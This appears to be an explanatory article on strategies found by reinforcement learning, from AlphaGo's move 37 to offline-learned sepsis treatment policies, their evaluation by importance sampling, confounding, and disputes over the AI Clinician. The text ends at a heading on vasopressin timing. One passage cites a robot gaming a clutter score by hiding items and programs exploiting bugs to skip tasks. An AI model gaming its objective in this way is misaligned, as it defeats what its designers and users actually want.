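# Strategies discovered by machines in medicine, finance and other high-stakes fields

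## What a machine-discovered strategy is, and how a system comes to find one

A machine-discovered strategy is a rule for acting that a computer program found by trial and error or by searching through possibilities, rather than one a person wrote into it. Researchers and companies have built such programs to recommend drug doses, set prices, trade shares and run industrial plants, and occasionally a program produces a strategy that specialists would have ruled out. The best-known example is a move in the board game Go. On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, and professional commentators at first took it for a mistake.

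In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is easiest to secure near the edges. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one to press it towards the edge, and on the fifth line it seems to let the opponent secure too much territory between the stones and the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, reprints an interview with David Silver of the AlphaGo team. Players learn from a very young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line, Silver explained, and when AlphaGo played it on the fifth, some of those watching thought the person placing its stones had misplaced one. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

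Some people saw the point of the move sooner than others. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised DeepMind, needed about ten seconds to see how the stone fitted the 18 black stones already on the board, according to a match report reproduced on cur.at. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* that the shoulder hit made sense of an early exchange that had looked premature, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. Six months later, DeepMind published commentaries on the whole match by Fan Hui and two professionals of the highest rank, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). Silver now considers the idea part of ordinary Go knowledge.

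Sources disagree about whether the move won the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls it decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The essay *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* rejects that reading, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. The win had many causes, so it can't settle whether the move was sound. Better evidence comes from AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), which ran the position through KataGo, a later Go program. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move, although the two programs may share blind spots because both learned by playing against themselves.

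After the match, Google expressed the hope that similar technology would find solutions that people overlook in other areas. The question here is whether it has done so in fields where a mistake can kill someone or lose a great deal of money. Move 37 was easier and safer to test, because the game was over the same afternoon, experts could study the position at leisure, and a bad move would have harmed nobody. It is much riskier for a doctor to wait and see whether a program is right when it recommends a dose that looks like a beginner's error.

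### States, actions, rewards and policies

AlphaGo uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time.

- The **state** is the situation as the program receives it: the stones on the board, or a patient's blood pressure and laboratory results.
- An **action** is one of the choices open in that state, such as a move, a dose or a price.
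- The **reward** is the number that the designers give the program to maximise, such as +1 for a win, survival, or profit.
- A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to every state the program can meet. "Strategy" means the same thing here.

Designers choose the reward a system maximises, and its strategy can look wrong to people who have a different reward in mind. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, not its margin of victory. It would choose a line with a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. Late in its second game against Lee Sedol, it made a move that commentators called a blatant error because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. But giving up points is not an error under AlphaGo's reward if it makes a win more likely.

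AlphaGo first learned from human games which moves experts tend to play. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, as Hassabis describes, and became more likely to make the choices that led to wins. During a match, it combined the resulting neural networks (layered statistical models with adjustable parameters) with a search through possible continuations. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, without human games. Silver says that over 40 days of training it found the corner patterns that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for patterns of its own. He attributes the novelty to many tiny discoveries that build on each other. The program tries a variation, keeps it if it wins more often, and builds the next variation on top. It doesn't favor human precedent unless its designers build in that preference.

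### Q-learning, with one step worked out

Several of the programs in medicine and pricing use a simpler method than AlphaGo's, which researchers call Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each state $s$ and action $a$. The number is an estimate of all the reward still to come if the program takes action $a$ now and the best available actions from then on. After each step the program observes the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$, and corrects the old estimate:

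$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the error, which is the new estimate of the step's value (the reward just received plus the value of the best next action) minus the table's previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the program corrects in each update. The discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward received now.

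A task from Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, shows why this can find strategies that people miss. A player makes ten moves through a network in which each link adds or subtracts points, from −50 to +400, and the highest-scoring links lie beyond links that lose points. In an invented example with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both estimates starting at zero, one link loses 50 points and leads to a node where the program already values the best onward link at 400. The error is −50 + 0.9 × 400 − 0 = 310, so the estimate for that link rises from 0 to 31. Another link adds 100 points but leads to a node where the best onward link is valued at only 100. Its error is 100 + 0.9 × 100 − 0 = 190, so its estimate rises to 19. After one correction each, the link that loses points already ranks higher.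 The program gets this result without looking ahead, because the correction moves the value of the later reward back through the table by one link, and further visits move it back another.

This works only if the program tries the costly link, so designers make it choose at random some of the time. The table provably converges on the correct values if the environment is fixed, the program repeats every action in every state enough times, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. That guarantee fails when several learners interact, because each keeps changing the others' environment. A table is also useless for a game like Go, which has around 10<sup>170</sup> positions. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates values for states the program has never met.

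The term $\max_{a'}$ selects the next action that the table rates highest, whatever the person or program in charge did next. Q-learning can therefore learn from someone else's decisions, which makes it attractive outside games, wherever people have kept records. But the maximum also favours overestimates. If the table overrates an action that hardly anyone took, the update passes the inflated value back to earlier states, and a fixed set of records may hold no case that would correct it.

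### Where a system can learn

Learning is least risky in a simulator, a computer model of the world where failure wastes only computing time. In five minutes of practice, the Q-learning program of Brinkmann and colleagues got through 1,000 networks, while human volunteers got through six. A simulator of Go is perfect because the rules define the game completely. Simulators of aircraft and fusion reactors rely on physics that engineers know well but not completely. Nobody has a model of comparable quality for a patient with failing circulation, and a program trained in a poor simulator learns what works in the simulator, which may not work in the patient.

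Live operation removes that worry because the program learns from the real market or machine, but every trial then has consequences. Choosing at random some of the time is harmless in a network puzzle, but it is expensive in a shop and indefensible in intensive care. Learning is also slow, since a program that changes its prices once a day gets only 365 results a year to learn from.

Finally, a system can learn only from records of what people did, without trying anything out. Researchers call this offline learning, and most work on sepsis has used it. It puts no one at risk during training, but the records show only what followed the decisions people made. They also suffer from confounding, where a hidden factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors give the strongest drug to the patients who look sickest, and the database does not record how sick they looked, the drug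 will seem to cause deaths.

Games avoid nearly all of these problems. Their rules are exact, a program can play as many rounds as its owner will pay to run, and nobody disputes the score. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games let people practise a small version of something important in life many times, in a setting that is "serious, but not serious". Medicine and finance have at most some of these advantages. A trading firm has a clear score, profit, but past prices happened only once and do not react to its orders. A hospital has thousands of cases but no agreed measure of how well a treatment went, since the treatment that is best for survival may not be best for disability or comfort.

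### Three verdicts and three questions

A surprising strategy can turn out to be an artefact, a rediscovery or a new strategy.

An **artefact** exists only because of a fault in the data, the simulator or the scoring. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose goal is to minimise visible clutter, which it could do by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. They distinguish a badly chosen score from a gap in the environment, such as a bug that lets the program skip the task. Records of human decisions can also produce artefacts through confounding, even when the score is sensible and there is no bug. The useful test is to repair the suspected fault and train the system again, which makes an artefact disappear.

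A **rediscovery** is a strategy that works but that people already knew. An example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any single round, yet both do badly if both betray. Programs that learned independently kept betraying each other. Researchers then built programs that took account of how their own moves would change the opponent's learning. These arrived at tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and betraying only in reply, a strategy theorists had studied for decades. A later system, M-FOS, found extortion strategies that mathematicians had described only about ten years before. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the dates had been slightly different, this would have counted as a machine-first discovery. Whether a strategy is called a rediscovery therefore depends on when the machine found it and how thoroughly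 someone searched the literature.

A **new strategy** is one that works and that practitioners in the field had not proposed or used before. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat leading professionals with "overbets", wagers many times larger than the money already on the table. Its co-creator Noam Brown recalls that strong players had ignored such bets because weak players made them for no reason. Similarly, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes Move 37 as looking at first like a beginner's move. In both games experts had a sound rule of thumb against a common error, but the rule also excluded the rare cases when the same action was right. Such strategies are therefore seldom entirely unfamiliar. Poker players had seen huge bets and Go players had seen shoulder hits, but they did not know when to use them.

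Three questions decide between the verdicts, and they apply to every case in medicine, finance and engineering as much as to Go.

*Was it new?* The comparison has to include what practitioners had considered and rejected, as well as what they did.

The strongest evidence that a strategy works on new cases is a prospective test, which uses cases that arise after the strategy is fixed, as in a clinical trial or live trading. AlphaGo's match in Seoul, which it won 4–1, was a test of this kind. But the match tested the whole policy and gave little evidence about any one move, and trials of treatment policies have the same limit. However striking it looks, a strategy drawn from records or a simulator remains unproven until someone runs such a test.

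People may accept or refuse a machine-discovered strategy because of its results, an explanation that satisfies them, the agreement of a second system, or the reputation of the people who built it. Refusal can be reasonable even when the results are good. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues that an all-or-nothing opening used by the program Diplodocus would probably raise his average result. He still does not play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average result, while people often protect themselves against the worst outcome. The disagreement is about which goal to pursue, so more data on Diplodocus would not resolve it.

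### Surprising and opaque

A strategy is surprising if experts did not expect it, and opaque if a competent person cannot find the reasons for it by examining the system that produced it. The two properties often occur together and are easy to confuse. Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 measures only surprise. Google gave the same figure for the move that turned the fourth game in Lee's favor, the only game he won, and Lee could explain that move.

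The overbet surprised players, but they soon understood that it forces an opponent with a good hand into a difficult choice, and they could then use it themselves. A strategy can also be opaque without being surprising, as when a program recommends the usual dose for reasons that are hard to trace through its millions of parameters. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a more extreme case. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that its results have not given people new intuitions, whereas AlphaGo's have. Biologists can still use AlphaFold's predictions, because a laboratory can check a predicted shape without knowing how the program reached it.

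Move 37 falls in between, because the networks supplied an evaluation but no argument. Hassabis said at the time that AlphaGo's estimate already favoured a win by the middle of that game, while the American Go E-Journal reported that professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. People worked out the explanations from the board. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, remembers an hour or two of "discussing and rationalizing" what the plan might be. Such an explanation can show that a move is good, but not that the program chose it for that reason, and skilled people can often find a plausible reason for a bad move too. In Go the final score exposes the mistake within hours. But a doctor who persuades herself to accept an odd recommendation may never learn whether it was wrong, because one patient's recovery or death does not show what the other treatment would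 have done.

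## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it affected about 250,000 people a year in the United Kingdom and killed 48,000 of them, according to MedPath's registry entry for a hospital study, *AI Clinician XP2*. Besides treating the infection, intensive-care doctors try to keep blood flowing to the organs. They give intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too much fluid can harm the organs. Guidelines give rough advice on using both treatments in the average patient, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and practice varies widely.

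That variation lets a program search the records for the choices that tended to come before survival. If every doctor gave the same dose in the same situation, the records would contain no evidence of what another dose would have done. Most of the dispute about machine-learned sepsis treatment is about whether the choices that came before survival also caused it.

### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

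*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known system of this kind, the AI Clinician. The team, led from Imperial College London, developed it by offline learning on 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database from a Boston teaching hospital. They kept back a fifth of these admissions to choose between candidate models, and ran the final test on another 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States, from a Philips database. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, in four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far.

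The method needs a finite table, so the researchers had to simplify the patient data and the treatments. A clustering algorithm grouped the measurements into 750 states. The researchers divided fluid doses into five levels (none, and four quarters of the range that doctors had given) and did the same with vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions. They also converted every vasopressor dose into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, so the policy cannot be used to decide when to add vasopressin, a different vasopressor. Other researchers later trained a separate policy for that decision.

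The reward came only at the end of a patient's record and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. With a discount factor of 0.99, an outcome 14 steps away counts about 87 percent as much as an immediate one.

For each state and action, the researchers counted how often patients had moved to each of the other states, to discharge or to death, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out rare transitions, those with fewer than five cases, so that the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors had used fairly often. The resulting table is a crude simulator of a patient with sepsis. A procedure called policy iteration then finds the best policy for it. It starts with a random policy $\pi$ and calculates the value of every state under that policy:

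$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,\big[\,R(s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after the policy's chosen action, and $R(s')$ is the reward on arrival. In each state, policy iteration switches to the action with the highest value according to these numbers. It then recalculates the values and repeats both steps until the action stays the same in every state. Unlike Q-learning, it works on the whole table at once, and its final policy is provably the best for that table.

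However, the table is only as reliable as its counts. In an invented example, the record ends one step after a given state. Doctors gave 1,000 patients in that state a moderate dose, and 700 lived. They gave 50 a high dose, and 40 lived. Without the discount, the moderate dose is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 and the high dose is worth 60, so policy iteration selects the high dose. This method does not account for the small number of patients given the high dose, or for any reason doctors may have had for choosing those 50.

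### Less fluid, more vasopressor

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test database received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent under the learned policy, which mostly recommended low doses. Doctors gave close to the recommended vasopressor dose in 58 percent of cases and close to the recommended amount of fluid in 36 percent. When their vasopressor dose differed from the recommendation, it was lower in three cases out of four.

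Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations, and rose the further doses were above or below them. Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre that announced the results, said the system had matched or bettered the human doctor's decision 98 percent of the time. Nobody had yet treated a patient on the system's advice, so "bettered" referred to estimated values rather than observed recoveries.

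The mortality pattern could arise solely because some patients were sicker than others, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A patient's dose can be far above the recommendation only if it is large, and doctors give large doses to people who are close to death. Patients who need little of either treatment receive doses close to almost any modest recommendation, and most of them survive.

The paper's other main result was an estimate of each policy's value on the scale from −100 to +100. In the test database, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. Since a death scores −100 and a survival +100, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8 percent of patients would have died, compared with the 16.4 percent the hospitals recorded. For the estimate to be right, the policy would have had to cut deaths by about half just by changing the doses of two existing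 treatments. According to the paper, attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality. Such a gain is still possible, but those failures are a good reason to examine how the estimate was made.

Clinicians had already suggested that an early low dose of vasopressor might spare patients excessive fluid, and the 2018 paper cites them and describes its results as support for that strategy. The AI Clinician's average recommendation is therefore at most a rediscovery. If the AI Clinician found anything new, it is in the detailed rule for how much fluid and vasopressor each patient should get and when, and a comparison of average doses cannot test that rule.

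### Scoring a policy that no patient has followed

The estimates of 56.9 and 84.5 come from off-policy evaluation, which uses data from people who followed one policy to estimate how a new one would have done. Komorowski and colleagues used a version called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have, so that these patients stand in for everyone else.

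Each patient $i$ gets a weight, which is a product over all the steps of that patient's record. With $G_i$ for the total discounted reward of that patient, the estimated value of the new policy is a weighted average:

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The numerator $\pi_1$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient actually received, and the denominator $\pi_0$ is the probability that doctors would choose it in that state. If the new policy always chose the same action in a given state, a single disagreement with the treatment given would make the whole weight zero. The researchers therefore treated the AI Clinician as taking its preferred action 99 percent of the time and some other action the remaining 1 percent. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice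 on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes the same method, with the remaining probability split equally among the other actions.

A useful companion to the estimate is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all patients have equal weights, but it is close to 1 when one patient's weight is far larger than all the others combined, however large the database.

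A hypothetical example shows how the method can go wrong. The records place 100 patients in the same severe state, and doctors must decide whether to treat each one. At the bedside, the doctors can see differences that the records lack. They treat the 90 patients who look worst, and 45 die. They leave the 10 milder cases untreated, and 2 die. Under the doctors' policy, 47 of the 100 patients die.

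Doctors withhold treatment from 10 percent of patients in this state, so under the policy "never treat", each untreated patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10 and each treated patient gets a weight of 0 / 0.9 = 0. The estimated mortality is (10 × 2) / (10 × 10), or 20 percent, which makes never treating anyone appear more than twice as safe as what the doctors did. The effective sample size is 100² / (10 × 10²) = 10 patients. A policy that withholds treatment 99 percent of the time gets nearly the same estimate, 20.3 percent.

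Suppose that 63 of the 90 treated patients would have died without treatment. Then the true mortality of "never treat" is 65 percent, and the estimates rank the two policies in the wrong order. This is confounding by severity. A larger database would not correct it, because 100,000 patients with the same proportions would give the same 20 percent estimate, only with an effective sample size of 10,000. A low effective sample size means that the estimate rests on few patients, but a high one does not rule out bias from a hidden factor. Recording the missing severity would expose the problem. The 90 sicker patients would then form a separate state in which doctors treated everybody, and the data would clearly contain no information about leaving such patients untreated.

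Real treatment involves a series of decisions, which makes the shortage of matching patients much worse. The Boston records averaged about 14 steps. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with a policy at each step, only one patient in 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 would match it throughout, or about five of the 79,073 in the test database. In practice, agreement is most likely to last in stable patients who need little treatment, which brings back the severity problem.

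*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examines learned policies for stroke drugs on a large patient registry. One weighted evaluation covered 44,894 patients but had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21 percent of the total. A common rule of thumb is at least 10 percent. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions of the model from different clusterings and kept the one whose value had the highest lower confidence limit on held-out Boston patients. They found the limits by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the patients at random and recalculating. They acknowledged that weighted importance sampling can be biased and that the limits may share the bias. They also recalculated the chosen policy's score with 500 different estimates of what doctors do in each state. The AI Clinician's lower limit was above the doctors'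 upper limit in 66.4 percent of these, so it had no clear advantage in about a third of them, even without considering hidden factors.

### The dispute over giving no drugs

For comparison, the team had scored two other policies on the Boston patients, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the no-drug policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They said that this "does not pass the smell test" and suspected that the scoring was flawed, because withholding fluid and vasopressors from every patient with sepsis would kill many of them.

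Their explanation was close to the invented example. Some patients die despite the best possible care, and these deaths count against the doctors who treated them. A learned policy that treats such patients differently isn't penalized for their deaths, because the method gives almost no weight to cases where the policy and the doctors disagree. About two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, which gives the milder cases still more influence.

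Jeter and colleagues built their own version of such a policy to see how it behaves. It also seemed to outperform the doctors. But it recommended no treatment for one patient whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 millimetres of mercury, the usual minimum target, for much of a 15-hour period.

That example has been influential, but it is weaker evidence about the AI Clinician than it first seems because the policy came from a different system. Jeter and colleagues had asked for the original code in October 2018 but did not have it when they did the work. They trained their own system on 5,366 patients, using one-hour time steps. All of these patients had received both fluid and vasopressors, and 40 percent of them died.

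Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected to the choice of patients and the use of a different model, which in their view ruled out any conclusion about whether their own results could be reproduced. They argued that leaving out everyone who had received only one treatment or neither removes one of the hardest decisions in medicine, whether to start treatment. They called the example "cherry-picked" and noted that this patient's own doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They thought something outside the data probably explained this. That may well be right, but it is a problem for both sides, because any policy learned from such records is based on decisions whose reasons are missing.

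The reply accepts the arithmetic on the no-drug policy but draws a different conclusion. When weighted importance sampling is used to score that policy, it discards everyone who received a drug, so the score comes from the healthiest patients and should not be compared with the others. The reply argues that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, because it would then mostly recommend giving no drugs, whereas it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors use them. The doctors' policy is closer to the no-drug policy than the AI Clinician's is, but it has the lowest score of the three.

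This answers the simplest form of the objection but not the general one, because a policy can gain from selective grading without recommending inaction. It can gain if the patients whose doctors agreed with it were better off in some way that the 750 states don't capture. For example, doctors may have kept some patients on a low dose of vasopressor because they were responding well, and moved the others up to a high dose. If the states don't include that response, the program would wrongly attribute the first group's better survival to the low dose.

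The reply also defends the table of transitions. It reports that simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy gave a mortality of 22.47 percent, against 22.5 percent in the data. This is good evidence that the table describes what doctors did and what followed, but the simulation doesn't test the departures from doctors' usual practice, which are where a learned policy gains its advantage. According to the reply, more than 5 percent of doctors had taken the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states, nearly a third, where at most 5 percent had.

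Two further disagreements were about the system's design. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to receive rewards during treatment for keeping blood pressure normal, so that it could learn what vasopressors are for. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that improving short-term measurements can worsen survival. They have a point about the goal, but with only one outcome per patient, the program has very little to learn from. It must estimate values for 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action from about 13,700 training patients.

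The other design question was the four-hour step. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within four hours, and the record then shows a normal average pressure together with a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warned that a program could learn from such records that patients with normal pressure need the drug. The reply conceded that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Policies learned with one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. These results are again estimates from records, but they support the 2019 complaint about the four-hour step.

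Both groups agreed that nobody should use the AI Clinician on patients yet. Its developers had called for prospective trials in the original paper, and later described it as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" as a medical device.

### When doctors stop treating

Intensive-care records can hide factors other than severity. When a patient is beyond saving, doctors and relatives often agree to stop aggressive treatment and focus on comfort. The vasopressor dose then falls while the laboratory results are at their worst. In a database that does not record the decision, the lower dose looks like a doctor responding to severe shock with less support.

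The AI Clinician's developers tried to filter out such cases. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of data collection, and died within the next 24 hours. This filter catches an abrupt withdrawal of vasopressors near the end of the record, but it would miss a patient who stayed on the same dose because everyone had agreed not to raise it.

In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) trained treatment policies with hourly decisions and a large reward for survival. In patients who went on to die, the policies consistently recommended vasopressors as death approached. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40 percent of the time, and their use of the drugs fell steeply in the last ten hours. The result held under several training methods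 and in patients whose records were not used in training.

The paper suggests that using vasopressors more often might help some high-risk patients. But it also says the difference does not mean doctors were wrong to give up on the drugs sooner, because families often decide to end extraordinary measures and the training data did not include those decisions. The program was maximising survival in cases where the doctors no longer were. Checking the result on new patients from the same database could not reveal this, since their records also leave out the families' decisions.

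A program that imitates doctors can make the opposite error. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) presents an audit designed to detect it. The paper compares two neural networks trained on MIMIC-III. The first predicts the doctor's next dose from the patient's measurements and previous doses. The second does not use previous doses, gives less weight to the most common actions, and is trained to improve on the doctors' results. The imitating network did better by the usual standards, with a lower prediction error (0.0098 against 0.0742) and a slightly higher estimated value (65.29 against 63.43).

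For the audit, Ren and Liao changed only one measurement in test patients' records: lactate, a substance that accumulates in the blood when the circulation fails. They set it to 15 levels, from low to extremely high. Guidelines call for more intensive support when lactate is high. The second network raised its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor by about 10 percent as lactate rose across this range. The imitating network cut its dose by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels, then partly reversed the cut at the extreme.

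In another test, the researchers lowered the blood pressure, first alone and then while raising heart rate and lactate, as happens when several organs are failing. The second network increased vasopressors more steeply when all three changed. The imitating network responded almost the same way in both cases. On MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital, the imitating network recommended less vasopressor when all three changed than when only blood pressure fell.

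Ren and Liao's explanation is that the imitating network learned from dying patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment. This is plausible and fits what Nanayakkara and colleagues saw, but the records don't label end-of-life decisions, so it remains an inference. The study has other weaknesses. Changing lactate while keeping every other measurement the same may produce combinations that no real patient would have. The lactate test covered only the first database, and the results of both the lactate and blood-pressure tests come from a single training run of each network. Ren and Liao also designed the network that passed. Passing shows only that a policy moves in the direction the guidelines prescribe, not that patients would do better.

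The finding undermines the common assurance that a learned policy must be safe if it stays close to what doctors do. The imitating network stayed very close to what doctors had done, including, it seems, their treatment of patients they were no longer trying to save. The finding does not apply directly to the AI Clinician, which optimises survival and does not imitate doctors.

An audit based on guidelines also conflicts with the search for new strategies, because it will fail a policy that contradicts the guidelines even when the departure is justified. This hardly matters for a program that imitates clinicians, since nobody expects it to find anything new. But a policy that optimises survival could fail either because of a fault in the records or because it had found a better treatment, and only treating patients could show which.

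### More estimates from the same database

Newer systems try to combine imitating doctors with searching for better outcomes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, trained on doctors' decisions, that proposes several of the same 25 dose combinations. A separate network, trained on patients' outcomes, then picks the most promising one. This is meant to limit the choice to treatments that doctors might plausibly give.

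On test patients from MIMIC-III, this policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' on the study's scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). The researchers used a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines importance weights with a model of outcomes and can tolerate errors in one of the two. This improves on weights alone, but it cannot correct for severity of illness or withdrawal of care if the records lack them.

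The system also gives the doctor a written rationale. A separately trained language model writes it after the dose is fixed, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence the choice. The choice itself comes from the network's estimate of value. The rationale therefore shows the doctor what in the chart is consistent with the recommendation, but not the reason for it, which the doctor would need to judge an unusual dose.

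Estimates from the same database can also disagree on basic questions, such as whether to favour intravenous fluid. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), a paper on learning from records in which the treatment decisions are partly hidden, compares three simple rules on 500 stays from MIMIC-III: always give fluid, never give it, or give it when a standard score of organ failure is 3 or higher. The paper's new method favours always giving fluid, with an estimated organ-failure total of 62.10 against 68.63 for never giving it (lower is better). According to the paper, allowing for hidden decisions can change how the rules compare. Its preferred rule leans towards fluid, while the AI Clinician leaned away from it. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because *Learning from the Unseen* measured organ failure and didn't consider doses, while the AI Clinician study measured survival.

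*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) observes that work on this problem has consistently used the same data and the same definition of states, actions and outcomes. The growing number of such papers is therefore not independent confirmation that better policies exist. If the Boston records bias one method's results, they are likely to bias the next method's in the same direction. The paper checks covariate balance, meaning whether patients are still comparable after weighting, but this check covers only what the hospital recorded.

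### Bedside studies in London

A prospective test would avoid most of these problems, and the Imperial group planned to work towards one in stages. In the first study, XP1, the AI Clinician was to run in "shadow mode", in which off-duty intensive-care doctors would see its recommendations for batches of pseudonymised patients and nobody's treatment would change. The protocol, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, dates from March 2022. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15 at two sites.

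The second study, XP2, would run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals, with a target of 64 participants. Senior doctors would see each recommended dose and say whether it seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The study would exclude patients who were not receiving full active care. This would keep end-of-life decisions out of the test, though they would remain in the records the system learned from.

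XP2 mainly measures practical things, such as how often the system is available, how long it takes to respond and how many of the necessary data fields are filled in at any hour. Even a complete success would therefore not show that the policy saves lives. The investigators describe XP2 as preparation for a large randomised trial across many hospitals that would measure patients' outcomes.

It is unclear how far the programme has got, partly because registry entries are often out of date. The XP2 entry describes XP1 as having already tested the system's safety, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists XP1 as still enrolling. MedPath lists XP2 as not yet recruiting, while another copy of the record, *AI Clinician XP2*, gives its status as "unknown", with planned dates of February to June 2023 and no update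 since February 2023. As of October 2026 the group does not appear to have published results from either study, or anything showing that either failed.

Researchers have shown the AI Clinician's recommendations to doctors in simulated cases, as in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. These experiments measure what doctors prescribe, not patient outcomes. Eight years after the original paper, no published trial has tested whether patients do better when their doctors follow the AI Clinician's recommendations.

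## When to start vasopressin, and how much insulin to give

In septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, the circulation fails and doctors give norepinephrine to raise the blood pressure. If that is not enough, they can add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels by a different mechanism. International guidelines suggest adding it when low to moderate doses of norepinephrine leave the pressure too low, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start, and practice varies. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy only to decide when to start vasopressin, a decision the AI Clinician could not make.

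In diabetes, a wrong dose of insulin shows up in the patient's blood glucose within hours, whereas a badly timed start of vasopressin is at most one of many possible causes of a death days later. This difference affects how researchers can train a policy and, even more, how they can test it.

### A yes-or-no decision every hour

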